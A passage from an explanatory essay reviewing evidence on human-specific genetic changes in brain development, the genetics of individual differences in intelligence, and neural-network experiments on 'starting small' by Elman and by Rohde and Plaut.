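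HARE5 raises the activity of FZD8, a gene for a receptor that affects how progenitors divide. Human HARE5 differs from the chimpanzee version at four DNA letters, and these differences take 17 bytes to specify by the calculation above.

In an early experiment, mouse embryos with the human version of HARE5 had brains 12% larger than embryos with the chimpanzee version (Duke Today, *Evolving a Bigger Brain With Human DNA*, 2015). *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* notes that the experiment didn't control for where the added DNA was inserted in the genome, which can alter how active it is. Liu, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis*, solved this problem by replacing the mouse's own HARE5 with the human one.

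The effect was about half as large this time, 6.5% according to the news site The Debrief. The journal published its referees' comments on the first version of the paper. One referee described a cortex about 6% larger with 12.5% to 21.9% more neurons. Another put the increase in size at only 2% to 3% and called it "extremely mild". That referee also pointed out that the team had counted neurons as a share of all cells, and this share would rise if the brain had fewer cells of other kinds.

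The stem-cell results are clearer because the team swapped the DNA letters in both directions. Human progenitors multiplied less with the chimpanzee letters, and chimpanzee progenitors multiplied more with the human ones, according to Duke University's *What Makes Us Human*. In the mice, activity in different cortical areas was also less closely linked. Liu, Silver and colleagues interpret this as the areas working more independently, but a referee suggested that it could mean lost connections.

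Other regulatory changes seem to work similarly. *TSC tunes progenitor balance and upper-layer neuron generation* links human enhancers to altered levels of the TSC proteins, which affect the balance of progenitors and the number of upper-layer neurons.

### The dispute over TKTL1

In 2022, Anneline Pinson and colleagues proposed that a single amino acid change in the protein TKTL1 helped modern humans produce more neurons in the frontal cortex than Neanderthals did. They regarded the modern version as essentially universal. But *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications* (Tajima, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in which 0.03% to 0.2% of living people carried the supposedly Neanderthal version.

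Those carriers make a direct test possible. *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults* reports little effect on the frontal lobes or overall cognition in 62 carriers from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The gene lies on the X chromosome, and 45 of the carriers were women who also had a modern copy. Only 16 men and one woman had no modern copy.

The average of 17 people has a 95% margin of error of about half a standard deviation, or seven points on an IQ scale. So the result is evidence against a large effect, but the study could have missed a small one. The result also shows the danger of relying on laboratory tissue, because a change that produces more progenitors in a dish may make little difference to an adult.

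### Slow synapses

The clearest evidence for developmental timing comes from synapses. *A cross-species proteomic map reveals neoteny of human synapse development* tracked more than 1,000 synaptic proteins in the cortex from mid-pregnancy to young adulthood. They matured two to three times more slowly in humans than in macaques and mice. Barker (2025) reports in *Protein tug-of-war controls pace of synaptic development, sets human brains apart* that some synapses in the prefrontal cortex aren't fully developed until a person's mid-20s.

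A duplicated gene explains part of the delay. Most mammals have a single gene called SRGAP2, which speeds up the maturation of synapses. Humans also have two partial copies, SRGAP2B and SRGAP2C, the latter of which appeared two to three million years ago. The delay seems to arise as follows:

1. The copies reduce the amount of the original SRGAP2 protein at the synapse.
2. SRGAP2 normally limits another protein, SYNGAP1, so SYNGAP1 builds up.
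3. SYNGAP1 slows the synapse's development and further limits SRGAP2.

*Synaptic neoteny of human cortical neurons requires species-specific balancing of SRGAP2-SYNGAP1 cross-inhibition* reports that reducing SRGAP2B and SRGAP2C in human neurons transplanted into the mouse cortex made their synapses develop much faster. In unmodified human neurons, the synapses still resembled those of a newborn baby when the mouse's own synapses were mature, according to Barker. Much of the timing must be set within the neurons themselves, since they kept a human pace inside a mouse.

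The timetable also affects whole circuits. Transplanted human neurons lacking SYNGAP1 began responding to sights three months early. Microglia, the brain's immune cells, also help set the pace. According to a preprint that Barker describes, human microglia matured slowly in rodents only if they had the human copies of SRGAP2. The protein CTNND2 helps bring SYNGAP1 to the synapse, and *CTNND2 moderates the pace of synaptic maturation* finds that SRGAP2C increases the accumulation of CTNND2 there.

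*Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys* examines the effects of SRGAP2C in a whole primate brain, using macaques that carry the gene. Their synapses matured more slowly, and myelination, the process that wraps nerve fibres in an insulating layer, was also slower. They also had more neurons in the deep layers of the cortex, so even this gene affects more than timing.

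### Extra connections from the same gene

SRGAP2C also changes wiring. In *A human-specific modifier of cortical connectivity and circuit function*, Schmidt, Zhao and colleagues (2021) bred mice that could produce the human protein in chosen cortical neurons. They infected a few of these neurons with a modified rabies virus that spreads backwards across one synapse, then counted the labelled input cells per starting cell. Neurons with SRGAP2C received more input from nearby excitatory cells and from distant cortical areas, but not from below the cortex.

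The team then trained about 20 ordinary mice and about 20 mice with SRGAP2C to tell two rough surfaces apart with their whiskers. Within 50 days, about 60% of the ordinary mice reached 75% correct, compared with about 90% of the mice with SRGAP2C. Two separate groups of animals showed the same difference. The combined result barely passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the true advantage could be much smaller.

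These mice were adults with mature synapses, so extra connections explain their learning more directly than slow maturation does. A longer immature period might still have helped produce the useful connections. The gene added synapses to apical dendrites but not to basal ones, and Wright and colleagues found different plasticity rules in the two types of dendrite. The gene could therefore also change how much each rule matters without changing either rule.

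Nobody has yet shown that slow maturation by itself makes people better learners. Pierre Vanderhaeghen and Franck Polleux, whose laboratories did much of this work, plan to test whether it lengthens critical periods. Mice with only one working copy of SYNGAP1 have a shorter period of plasticity and learn poorly, which fits the idea that slow maturation helps learning. But Gavin Rumbaugh, a neuroscientist who studies the gene, told Barker that "all kinds of other things happen" in these mice. He thinks the SYNGAP1 protein's large effect on the branching of dendrites probably matters more.

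### FOXP2 and NOVA1

FOXP2 became famous because families with damaged copies have severe speech problems. The protein regulates other genes, and the human version differs from the chimpanzee's at two amino acids. Neanderthals had both changes too, and broader surveys of human genomes have found no sign of recent selection, as Tajima and colleagues recount. Speech depends on FOXP2, but that doesn't show that changes to the gene made speech possible.

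Mice with the human version of FOXP2 call differently, but the evidence in adults is mixed. One study found hardly any change, while another found qualitative changes in more natural conditions. In 2009, Wolfgang Enard and colleagues reported that these mice also had more plastic synapses in the striatum and less dopamine in the brain, and tended to explore less. FOXP2 is therefore the most plausible candidate for a human-specific genetic change that altered a learning rule. But the striatal neurons also had longer dendrites, so a change in architecture could be responsible.

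The protein NOVA1 affects splicing, the process by which cells cut and rejoin RNA before using it to make a protein. One amino acid in NOVA1 differs between modern humans and Neanderthals, and all but six of 650,058 human sequences in a database had the modern form. Tajima and colleagues gave mice the modern human form. The protein still attached to RNA as before, and the mice developed normally and had normal brain weight relative to body weight, but 720 splicing events changed in the midbrain. The affected genes included four of the 22 listed in databases as associated with vocal behaviour, where about one would be expected by chance.

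Pups separated from their mothers also produced fewer calls with jumps in pitch, and adult males' highest-pitched calls varied more in frequency. Neither the pups nor the adult males called significantly more or less often. The team measured many features of the calls, which makes it more likely that some differences arose by chance, and mothers showed no preference for either kind of pup call. Evidence from human tissue is also mixed. One research group found that restoring the ancestral form of NOVA1 altered organoids, but another did not.

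Mouse calls are mostly innate, whereas speech is learned, so it's hard to tell from mice what the NOVA1 change did for people. If it altered a calling circuit in the brainstem, that would be evidence that the genome specifies architecture, specifically hardwired behaviour. If it made some sounds more satisfying to produce or hear, that would be evidence that the genome specifies the reward function, but nobody has tested whether it did.

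The changes to two other proteins, KIF18a and KNL1, fit none of the four answers. In *Longer metaphase and fewer chromosome segregation errors*, Mora-Bermúdez, Kanis and colleagues (2022) put the modern human forms of both proteins into mice. Progenitors in the cortex then spent longer in metaphase, a stage of cell division, and made fewer errors in separating their chromosomes. Fewer such errors could affect almost anything that forms in the brain afterwards.

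### Screens of fast-changing DNA

Most of the genes above drew attention individually, but surveys of human accelerated regions (HARs) examine many stretches of DNA at once. HARs hardly changed over long periods of evolution, then changed unusually fast in the human lineage. HARE5 is one of about 3,000 HARs, which average 260 DNA letters each. According to *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development*, 96% lie outside protein-coding DNA, and almost half may be enhancers.

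Progress in determining what human accelerated regions (HARs) do has been slow. *A Systematic Review of the Human Accelerated Regions in Schizophrenia* found that only 29 had been tested individually, and most of those acted as enhancers of genes involved in brain development. In *Resolving the three-dimensional interactome of human accelerated regions*, Pal, Noble and colleagues (2025) mapped which genes HARs physically contact in human and chimpanzee cells. They conclude that HARs mostly changed the activity of genes they already controlled in the common ancestor, rather than acquiring new ones. These changes look more like adjustments to existing gene regulation than new functions, though such adjustments can still have large effects.

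Not every HAR affects the brain. *Modeling uniquely human gene regulatory function via targeted humanization* traced the effects of one HAR, HACNS1, to the developing limbs. Fast change also does not prove that natural selection favoured it. *Interrogating the Regulatory Function of HAQERs during Human Cortical Development* examined another set of fast-changing regions and found that a bias in DNA repair played an important role in the changes. This bias tends to replace some DNA letters with G or C whether or not the result is useful.

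Complete genomes are improving these lists. Duplicated genes lie in repetitive DNA, which older methods often couldn't assemble, and complete great ape sequences became available only in 2025. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes* used complete genomes and differences among living people to refine the catalogue of fast-changing regions. Close comparison can also show that a gene considered human-specific arose before humans did. Several other primates have sequences resembling NOTCH2NL, but only humans appear to make the protein in the developing brain, according to *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications*.

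The few genetic changes with large effects may also be unrepresentative. *Human-specific morphoregulatory signatures in basal radial glia characterise neocortex evolution* identifies several hundred genomic regions that differ between species in a single type of progenitor, and notes that many adaptive changes probably have effects too small to detect one at a time.

### Growth, timing and the missing drives

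Sorting the known changes by their main measured effect gives this table:

| Effect | Change | Result | Answer it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell number | ARHGAP11B | Larger, folded cortex in marmoset fetuses | Architecture |
| Cell number | NOTCH2NL | More progenitors, later neuron production | Architecture |
| Cell number | HARE5 | Cortex roughly 6% larger in mice | Architecture |
| Cell number | TSC enhancers | More upper-layer neurons | Architecture |
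| Cell number, disputed | TKTL1 | More neurons in laboratory tests, little effect in living carriers | Architecture, if real |
| Timing | SRGAP2B and SRGAP2C | Slower synapse maturation | Developmental timing |
| Connectivity | SRGAP2C | More inputs from within the cortex | Architecture |
| Synaptic rule | FOXP2 | More plastic synapses in the mouse striatum | Learning rule, tentatively |
| Drive | No clear case | Less exploration in FOXP2 mice could have several causes | Reward function, very weakly |
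| Vocal behaviour | NOVA1 | Altered calls in mice | Probably architecture |
| Cell division | KIF18a, KNL1 | Fewer chromosome errors | None of the four |

Growth is the most common effect in the table, and this pattern must be partly real. According to Chen and Macosko, the human cortex is about twice the size of a chimpanzee's, so some genetic changes must have enlarged it. Slow synapse maturation is also a real human trait, since researchers established it by comparing over 1,000 proteins rather than by starting from a gene they had already chosen. These observations show that growth and timing changed, but not that drives changed less.

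Because of how researchers choose genes, the table would look much the same even if genetic changes to drives were common. *Evolution and cell-type specificity of human-specific genes preferentially expressed in progenitors* started with human-specific genes that are active in progenitors of the fetal cortex, then chose NOTCH2NL from among them for testing. *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?* describes a similar filter for HARE5, whose discoverers wanted to explain the human cortex and compared nearly 2,700 HARs with lists of enhancers active in developing neural cells. The complete-genome study tested eight of its fast-changing regions in the brain, all in the cortex of mouse embryos. None of these filters would have selected a stretch of DNA that acted only in the adult hypothalamus.

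The measurements also favor finding changes in the cortex over changes in drives. A larger cortex is visible in a photograph, and extra progenitors can be detected in an organoid that contains only cortical tissue. A drive may depend on a few thousand neurons deep in the brain, and *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* notes that conventional counting can't reliably detect the loss of several hundred cells in a group that small. There is also no standard test in mice for a slight increase in the desire for admiration.

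Suppose evolution made 100 changes to cortical growth and 100 to drives. If researchers detect 20% of the growth changes and 1% of the drive changes, they will find 20 changes to growth and one to drives. These detection rates are invented, but a bias of this size seems quite possible, so the absence of drives from the table is very weak evidence against the reward answer. NOVA1 is a useful exception because researchers picked it for its altered protein, not for any known role in cortical growth. It turned out to be most active in the midbrain and to leave brain size unchanged.

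A fairer study would draw human-specific changes at random from all three kinds, regardless of whether they are active in the cortex. Researchers could run reporter assays on the human and chimpanzee versions of the regulatory sequences in cells from the cortex, striatum, hypothalamus and midbrain, at several ages. They could then breed mice with a random subset of all the changes and give every line the same tests, without knowing which was which. Besides brain size and synapse maturation, the tests should include changes at single synapses, dopamine responses to food, and the rebound in social contact after isolation that Liu, Rahman and colleagues measured.

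Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 64 animals per group. Testing thirty changes would require about 2,000 mice, plus controls, and detecting smaller effects would require many more. Mouse experiments would still miss any drive that needs a human circuit to express it. To find such drives, researchers would have to compare individual cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem of humans, chimpanzees and macaques, looking for cell types or connections that only humans have.

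## Genetic differences in intelligence among people

Nearly everyone has the gene ARHGAP11B and slowly maturing synapses. But people differ at millions of DNA letters, and geneticists can search those differences for effects on thinking without first choosing a gene. They usually measure intelligence with reasoning tests. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and most studies try to measure what the scores have in common.

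### How small effects make a bell curve

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that genetic differences account for:

h² = V_G / V_P

Here V_P is the variance of the trait, which measures how widely people differ in it, and V_G is the part of that variance due to genetic differences.

Early in the twentieth century, geneticists argued about whether genes, which come in distinct forms, could explain traits that vary smoothly along a bell curve, such as height and test scores. *Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks* recounts how R. A. Fisher settled the argument in 1918 by showing that many genes with small effects add up to a smooth distribution.

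Suppose a DNA letter has two equally common forms, one of which slightly raises test scores. Everyone has two copies of the letter, so 25% of people have no copies of the higher-scoring form, 50% have one and 25% have two. With four such letters, each person has eight copies. About 27% of people have exactly four copies of the higher-scoring form, and 0.4% have eight.

Suppose 10,000 DNA letters affect IQ, each with two equally common versions, and each copy of a higher-scoring version adds 0.15 points. Everyone carries two copies of each letter, so the average person has 10,000 higher-scoring copies out of 20,000, with a standard deviation of √(20,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 71. The distribution is very nearly a bell curve, so about two-thirds of people have between 9,929 and 10,071. In IQ points, the genetic standard deviation is 71 × 0.15, or 10.6. IQ scores have a standard deviation of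 15, so the heritability is 10.6² / 15², or 0.5. Someone who is 21 points above average for genetic reasons has only 1.4% more higher-scoring copies than the average person.

### Association studies

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) looks for such letters by testing millions of them, one at a time. For each letter, researchers count how many copies of one form each person has, and fit a line:

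test score = constant + b × copies + adjustments for age, sex and ancestry

With so many tests, some letters will appear to matter by chance. Researchers therefore accept a result only if chance alone would produce one that strong fewer than 5 times in 100 million tests. In the example above, each letter explains 0.005% of the variance, so a study would need about 600,000 people to have a 50% chance of detecting any particular letter.

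Earlier researchers had tested a few plausible genes in small samples. According to the review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, they found replicable results only for APOE. One form of this gene is associated with slightly lower scores in old age and explains about 1% of the variance in those scores.

*Genome-wide association meta-analysis in 269,867 individuals* (Savage, Jansen and colleagues, 2018) combined 14 groups of participants and found 205 regions of the genome associated with intelligence. The largest study so far, *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias* (van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, 2026), covered 490,700 people and found 620 independent associations. Many of them had never taken the fluid intelligence test, so the team estimated their scores from 82 other variables. The estimates correlated only 0.46 with real scores,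 and the team thinks that using them probably introduced some influence of social circumstances into the results.

Years of schooling are easier to record than test scores, so those studies are larger. Okbay, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families*, compared their results with earlier studies. The last column of this table gives the predictive power of a polygenic score, which adds up a person's copies of many variants, each weighted by its estimated effect:

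| People in the study | Independent associations | Variance in schooling explained by the score |
|---|---|---|
| 126,559 | 4 | 2.6% |
| 293,723 | 74 | 5.8% |
| 405,072 | 162 | 6.9% |
| 1,131,881 | 1,271 | 10.1% |
| 3,037,499 | 3,952 | 13.3% |

In the largest study, each copy of the median variant was associated with 1.4 more weeks of schooling. In one American sample, 7% of people in the lowest tenth of polygenic scores had finished college, compared with 71% in the highest tenth. But people with the same score differed so much that Okbay and colleagues say it can't meaningfully predict one person's schooling. Savage and colleagues' polygenic score for intelligence explained at most 5.2% of the variance.

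### Comparisons within families

A polygenic score can predict how much schooling a person gets even if the variants it counts don't affect that person's brain. Parents who pass on variants associated with schooling may also have more money and more books. These variants can also be more common in places with better schools, and people tend to marry partners with similar education.

Studying families can separate these effects. Each parent passes on one of their two copies of a DNA letter at random, so a study that adjusts for the parents' genes can isolate the effect of the copy the child received, which geneticists call the direct effect. In *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations*, Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues (2025) found that direct effects on schooling had a correlation of only 0.69 with the effects that an ordinary study would estimate.

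Okbay and colleagues found that the polygenic score's direct effect on schooling was 0.556 times its ordinary effect. Variance explained depends on the square of the effect, so direct effects account for about 31% of the score's predictive power, or roughly 4% of the variance in schooling. For cognitive tests the ratio was 0.824, so direct effects account for 68% of the predictive power. Other studies found larger drops. *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* reports that the association with IQ was 48% weaker within families than between them. *Genetic associations between non-cognitive skills and academic achievement over development* reports that the association between a cognitive ability score and school achievement was over one-third weaker within families.

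Associations with individual variants can also disappear after adjusting for the parents' genes. In the Norwegian study *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning*, 26 variants were associated with educational achievement, but only one remained so after this adjustment. Many of the other 25 may still have real effects, since the adjustment made the estimates 37% less precise.

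Even a direct genetic effect may work partly through the outside world. A child born with a slightly stronger liking for puzzles may seek them out and get better at them. *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* (Malawsky, Koko and colleagues, 2026) followed 6,495 British children and found that polygenic scores predicted IQ better as the children grew from 4 to 16. Innate differences in what children enjoy could explain this, and so could differences in circuits that mature late. The study couldn't distinguish the genetic influences on IQ at different ages, which is some evidence against a separate set of genes becoming the main influence in adolescence.

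None of these results explain average differences between groups. If a gardener sows the same mixture of seeds in rich soil and in poor soil, the differences within each plot can be entirely genetic while the difference between the plots is entirely due to soil. High heritability within two groups is therefore compatible with a purely environmental gap between them. Comparing the groups' polygenic scores doesn't reveal the cause of the gap. Most large studies used people of European ancestry, and the schooling score was only 11% to 15% as accurate in Americans of African ancestry as in people of European ancestry. Scores also reflect environmental differences that happen to accompany ancestry.

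### Twins, common variants and whole genomes

Before researchers could read DNA cheaply, they estimated heritability from twins. Identical twins share nearly all their genetic variants, and fraternal twins share about half. If identical twins' scores correlate 0.8 and fraternal twins' correlate 0.5, doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.6. This assumes that identical twins don't have more similar environments than fraternal twins do. Van den Berg and colleagues cite estimates of 0.6 to 0.8 for intelligence, based on twins and comparisons of siblings.

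The common variants measured in association studies account for much less of the variation, about 0.19 in Savage and colleagues' data. Part of the gap comes from poor measurement. The test in UK Biobank, which supplied most of the participants, has only 13 or 14 questions, and when people take it twice, their scores correlate at about 0.6. If the rest of the variation in scores is random error, the heritability that van den Berg and colleagues found for the first round of testing would rise from 0.23 to 0.38 (0.23 / 0.6) on a test without that error.

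Rare variants explain some of the heritability that common variants don't. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed the complete genomes of 347,630 people. On average across 34 traits and diseases, the genetic variants they measured accounted for about 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives, including 20 percentage points from rare variants. These traits differ too much for the average to be used as an estimate for intelligence.

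*The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won The Missing Heritability Debate* recounts how both sides of the long dispute over heritability claimed this result as support. The 88% figure suggests that little heritability is missing. But *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* reports that three recent methods put average heritability across traits at only about 30%, and argues that estimates from relatives can include an unknown amount of shared environment. So it is still uncertain whether the high twin estimates for intelligence are right.

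### Rare damaging variants

Some rare variants stop a gene from producing a working protein. Too few people carry any one of them for an ordinary association study, so researchers group all the damaging variants in a gene and compare carriers with everyone else.

van den Berg and colleagues found 26 genes in which rare damaging variants were associated with test scores, and in every case the carriers scored lower. Typical effects were between a quarter of a standard deviation and a full one, or about 4 to 15 IQ points. Fourteen of the genes were already known causes of developmental disorders, yet the results barely changed when the team excluded people with a recorded diagnosis. A damaged gene can evidently lower someone's scores without causing a disorder that doctors recognise.

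Rare variants in protein-coding DNA can have large effects on the few people who carry them, but they explain little of the variation in the population. Malawsky and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1% of the variance in adult cognitive performance. In their own data, the harm from these variants was greatest in early childhood and faded by age 16. Some of the variants may slow cognitive development more than they limit adult ability.

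The 26 genes have different functions. PCLO is involved in passing signals across synapses, CACNA1A makes part of a channel that lets calcium into neurons, and KDM5B helps regulate other genes. Each could affect several parts of the training program at once. For instance, a faulty calcium channel could alter both how a neuron fires and how its synapses change.

### From associated genes to mechanisms

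Savage and colleagues tested whether genes near the common variants associated with intelligence were unusually active in particular cells. Of the 24 types of brain cell they tested, medium spiny neurons, the main neurons of the striatum, had the strongest association, followed by pyramidal neurons of the hippocampus and cortex. The associated genes also regulated the development of the nervous system, the formation of neurons, or the structure and activity of synapses more often than expected by chance.

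It's tempting to match these results to the candidate answers. Spiny neurons receive the dopamine signals that strengthen synapses in Yagishita's experiments, so they suggest a learning rule, while the developmental genes suggest architecture or timing. But there are several weak steps between an associated variant and a mechanism:

1. People inherit neighbouring DNA letters together, so the associated letter may only sit near the one that matters.
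2. Most associated variants lie outside protein-coding DNA and could affect a distant gene. Savage and colleagues used three methods to link variants to genes. Together the methods named 859 genes, but all three agreed on only 139.
3. Most genes are active in many kinds of cell. Twenty-four types is also a coarse division, given that mouse atlases contain about 5,000 clusters, and the cell that matters may not have been among those tested.
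4. Even the right gene in the right cell could affect the cell's growth, its connections or its synapses.

The first three steps may reveal little, as the gene SLC39A8 shows. One common variant of the gene is an unusually clear candidate because it changes an amino acid in the gene's protein, which carries metals such as manganese and zinc into cells. But this isn't enough to tell whether the variant affects learning rules, architecture, rewards or timing.

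The evidence on myelin, the insulation around nerve fibers, is also mixed. *A combined analysis of genetically correlated traits identifies 187 loci* found signs that genes for myelination matter to intelligence. But Okbay and colleagues found a relatively weak signal for schooling in genes typical of glia, the non-neuronal cells, some of which make myelin.

The link with brain size is easier to interpret. Scanning studies usually find a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 between brain volume and intelligence test scores, so volume accounts for 4% to 9% of the variance in scores. In *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume*, Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2020) identified genes associated with both brain volume and intelligence. This fits the idea that having more brain cells helps, but most differences in intelligence must come from something other than size.

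### The omnigenic model

Another reason for caution is that a gene may affect intelligence only because it affects other genes. Boyle and colleagues proposed the omnigenic model, in which nearly every gene active in the relevant tissue has some influence on a trait. In this model, a small set of core genes affects the trait directly, while the others, called peripheral genes, act through gene regulatory networks, where a change to one gene slightly alters the activity of many more.

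Peripheral genes can account for most of the genetic variance because there are so many of them. For example, a trait might have 10 core genes and 10,000 peripheral ones, with a variant in a peripheral gene having a twentieth of the effect of one in a core gene. Variance scales with the square of the effect, so each peripheral gene would contribute 1/400 as much variance as a core gene. If each core gene contributes 1 unit, the core genes contribute 10 units in total and the peripheral genes 25, or 71% of the genetic variance.

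*GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* reports that very many genetic variants affect even the level of urate, a waste product in the blood. Urate level is a much simpler trait than intelligence, so thousands of associations don't imply that a trait needs thousands of separate instructions. It isn't known how well a division into core and peripheral genes fits intelligence. A test score reflects attention, memory and other abilities, each of which could have its own core genes.

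If the model is right, most genes in an association study identify which tissues matter but don't explain much about how those tissues work. *A practical view of fine-mapping and gene prioritization* calls this a major challenge, because laboratory tests may not detect these genes' small, indirect effects.

### Differences between people and the design they share

The many small genetic effects on intelligence look like adjustments to a system that everyone has. If people differed because some had a reasoning module and others lacked it, a few variants should have large effects. Suppose 10% of copies of a gene were broken, and the 1% of people with two broken copies lacked a module and lost 30 IQ points. That gene alone would explain about 4% of the variance in intelligence. The strongest common variants for schooling each explain only about 0.04% of the variance in schooling.

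A missing module would also produce a dominance effect, meaning that the effects of a gene's two copies don't simply add up. One working copy would be enough to build the module, so a person with one broken copy would do as well as a person with none. Okbay and colleagues looked for dominance effects on schooling in 2.6 million people and found none among common variants, even though they could probably have detected one that explained just 0.0015% of the variance. Rare variants could still have such effects.

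So ordinary differences in intelligence probably don't come from common variants that add or remove whole modules. It doesn't follow that the shared system has no modules. Under the simple additive model, one variant contributes this much to the variance:

2p(1 − p)a²

Here p is the frequency of one form of the gene and a is the effect of each copy. If everyone has the same form, p is 1 and the contribution is zero, however large a is. A gene for a receptor that every synapse needs in order to strengthen could therefore be essential to thought but contribute nothing to heritability. Damaged copies of FOXP2 impair speech, but they are so rare that they explain almost none of the variation in speech among people.

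Purifying selection makes this blind spot worse by removing variants that break important parts. We would therefore expect common variants to have small effects whether the brain was one general learner or many specialised modules. Height has the same pattern. Most 100,000-letter stretches of the genome seem to contribute to it, even though the skeleton is made of separate bones.

Rare damaging variants are more useful for studying the brain's design, since they break parts that nearly everyone has. But the test in UK Biobank measures only verbal and numerical reasoning. A carrier who had trouble recognising faces or felt little need for company might still get a normal score. Researchers would have to give carriers separate tests of perception, language, learning speed and social motivation to find out whether damage to one gene impairs one ability or many.

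## Tests of starting small in machine learning

A gene that slows the development of a child's synapses usually has other effects too, so genetic studies can't easily isolate the effect of timing. Engineers can isolate it by training two copies of a neural network that differ only in their training schedule. Researchers have done this since the early 1990s to test the idea of "starting small", which is that a learner that begins with simple material or limited capacity may end up performing better than one that faces the full task from the start.

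If the idea is right, the genome could improve learning with very little information. A schedule with five stages, each with one byte for its length and one for a memory limit, takes ten bytes. The DNA that carries out the schedule would take up more space, but far less than the DNA that specifies the wiring of cell types.

Starting small can mean staging the data, by sorting the training material from easy to hard, or staging the learner, whose memory or eyesight improves while the material stays the same. The staged learner is more relevant to what the genome specifies, because genes can set how fast a child's memory grows but not what parents say to the child.

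### Elman's growing memory

In *Learning and development in neural networks*, Elman (1993) tested both versions on a small artificial language. Verbs had to agree with their nouns in number, some verbs needed an object, and clauses could contain other clauses. One of his sample sentences was "dogs see boys who cats who mary feeds chase", which means that dogs see some boys, cats chase those boys, and Mary feeds the cats.

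The network received one word at a time and predicted the next. At each step it also received a copy of the previous activity of its 70 hidden neurons, which was its only memory of earlier words. The code for each word contained no information about its meaning or grammatical category, so the network had to learn to distinguish nouns from verbs during training.

Training on the full language from the start failed. The network sometimes matched a main verb to a noun many words earlier, yet made mistakes such as "the girl chase" with neighbouring words. Elman then tried two schedules:

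| Phase | Staged data: share of complex sentences | Staged learner: words before the memory is wiped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 3 to 4 |
| 2 | 25% | 4 to 5 |
| 3 | 50% | 5 to 6 |
| 4 | 75% | 6 to 7 |
| 5 | 100% | Never wiped |

In the first schedule, the network went through 10,000 new sentences five times in each phase. In the second, the network received the full language throughout, but Elman reset its memory to a neutral value every few words. The first phase of this schedule took twelve passes instead of five, because much of the input was useless to a network with such a short memory. Both schedules worked: the network with staged data scored 0.852 on a scale where 1 means that the predicted probabilities of the next word match the real ones perfectly, and the one with a growing memory did about as well.

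Elman argues that a short memory helps by filtering the input. A network that remembers only three or four words can learn only from short sentences and fragments, but these are enough to teach it to tell nouns from verbs and singular from plural, and to show which verbs take objects. Once it has learned these distinctions, it can misinterpret a nested clause in far fewer ways.

On this account, the order matters because a network gets harder to change as it learns. Each weight update is proportional to the slope of the neuron's response, which for Elman's neurons is a(1 − a), where a is the neuron's activity between 0 and 1. The slope is 0.25 at an activity of 0.5 but only 0.0099 at 0.99, where the same error changes the weight about 1/25 as much. Errors therefore have little effect on a network that has firmly learned a wrong rule. This rigidity results from learning itself and doesn't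 require a developmental timetable.

Starting small can also do harm. For example, a network may have to output 1 only when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If the trainer withholds the case in which both inputs are 1 until late in training, the network typically learns to output 1 when at least one input is 1, which fits the other three cases, and then can't unlearn that rule. So a schedule helps only if the early examples lead the network toward the right rule.

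### "Less is more"

Elman linked his result to the psychologist Elissa Newport's "less is more" proposal, which was meant to explain why people who learn a language in childhood usually end up better at it than people who start as adults. Late learners tend to use whole words or phrases as fixed units, often in the wrong place, while young native learners more often leave pieces out. Newport suggested that children benefit from their poor short-term memory.

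Suppose, for example, that a word has three parts, such as a stem and two endings, and the situation has three features that those parts might express. There are seven ways to pick one or more of the parts, and likewise for the features, so an adult who remembers the whole word has 49 possible pairings to consider, while a child who retains only one part has seven. Newport also thought that the parts of a word that stand out to the ear are often the parts that carry meaning, and that adults pay less attention to this because they rely more on analysis.

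The errors fit Newport's account, but they don't show that memory is the cause. Adults already speak another language, hear a different kind of speech and have more mature synapses, and any of these could explain the errors.

### Rohde and Plaut's failure to find the benefit

In *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, Douglas Rohde and David Plaut (1997) repeated Elman's experiment with staged data and got the opposite result. They used nearly the same network, with 6,936 weights, and trained it on six languages. One language had no rules about meaning. The other five had such rules, which made them more like English. For example, anyone could walk, but only a human could walk something else, and it had to be a dog. These five languages differed in how often the rules also linked a noun to the clause that described it.

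Rohde and Plaut trained 240 networks on six languages, 20 under each condition. Half of the networks trained only on a set in which 75% of the sentences were complex. The others worked up to that set through sets with 0%, 25% and 50%. Rohde and Plaut then compared the best 16 networks from each condition. Starting with the 75% set gave better results overall, and starting small didn't do better in any language. The networks learned the task reasonably well, since their average error per word fell from 2.6 to between 0.02 and 0.1.

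They then looked for conditions that would favour starting small and found one in which every sentence was complex and the inner clauses carried no information about the outer ones, not even whether the noun was singular or plural. Under that condition, starting small reduced the error from 0.105 to 0.064. Natural languages are rarely like this. In their own language only dogs bark, so in "dogs who bark chase cats" the word "bark" in the inner clause carries information about the subject outside it.

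They argue that networks of this kind start small without any help, first learning links between neighbouring words and then using these to find links between words further apart. Training on simple sentences lets the network learn habits that it must later unlearn.

It's less clear why Elman's network failed on the full language. Rohde and Plaut used a different error measure, a lower learning rate and much larger random starting weights. When they switched to settings like Elman's, the squared error was 0.088 for the full language and 0.107 for starting small, compared with 0.0042 under their own settings. The switch therefore raised the error about twentyfold, and starting small didn't reduce it. Elman's settings are the most likely cause of his network's failure, although he reported that the failure persisted when he varied them, and Rohde and Plaut couldn't reproduce his success with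 starting small.

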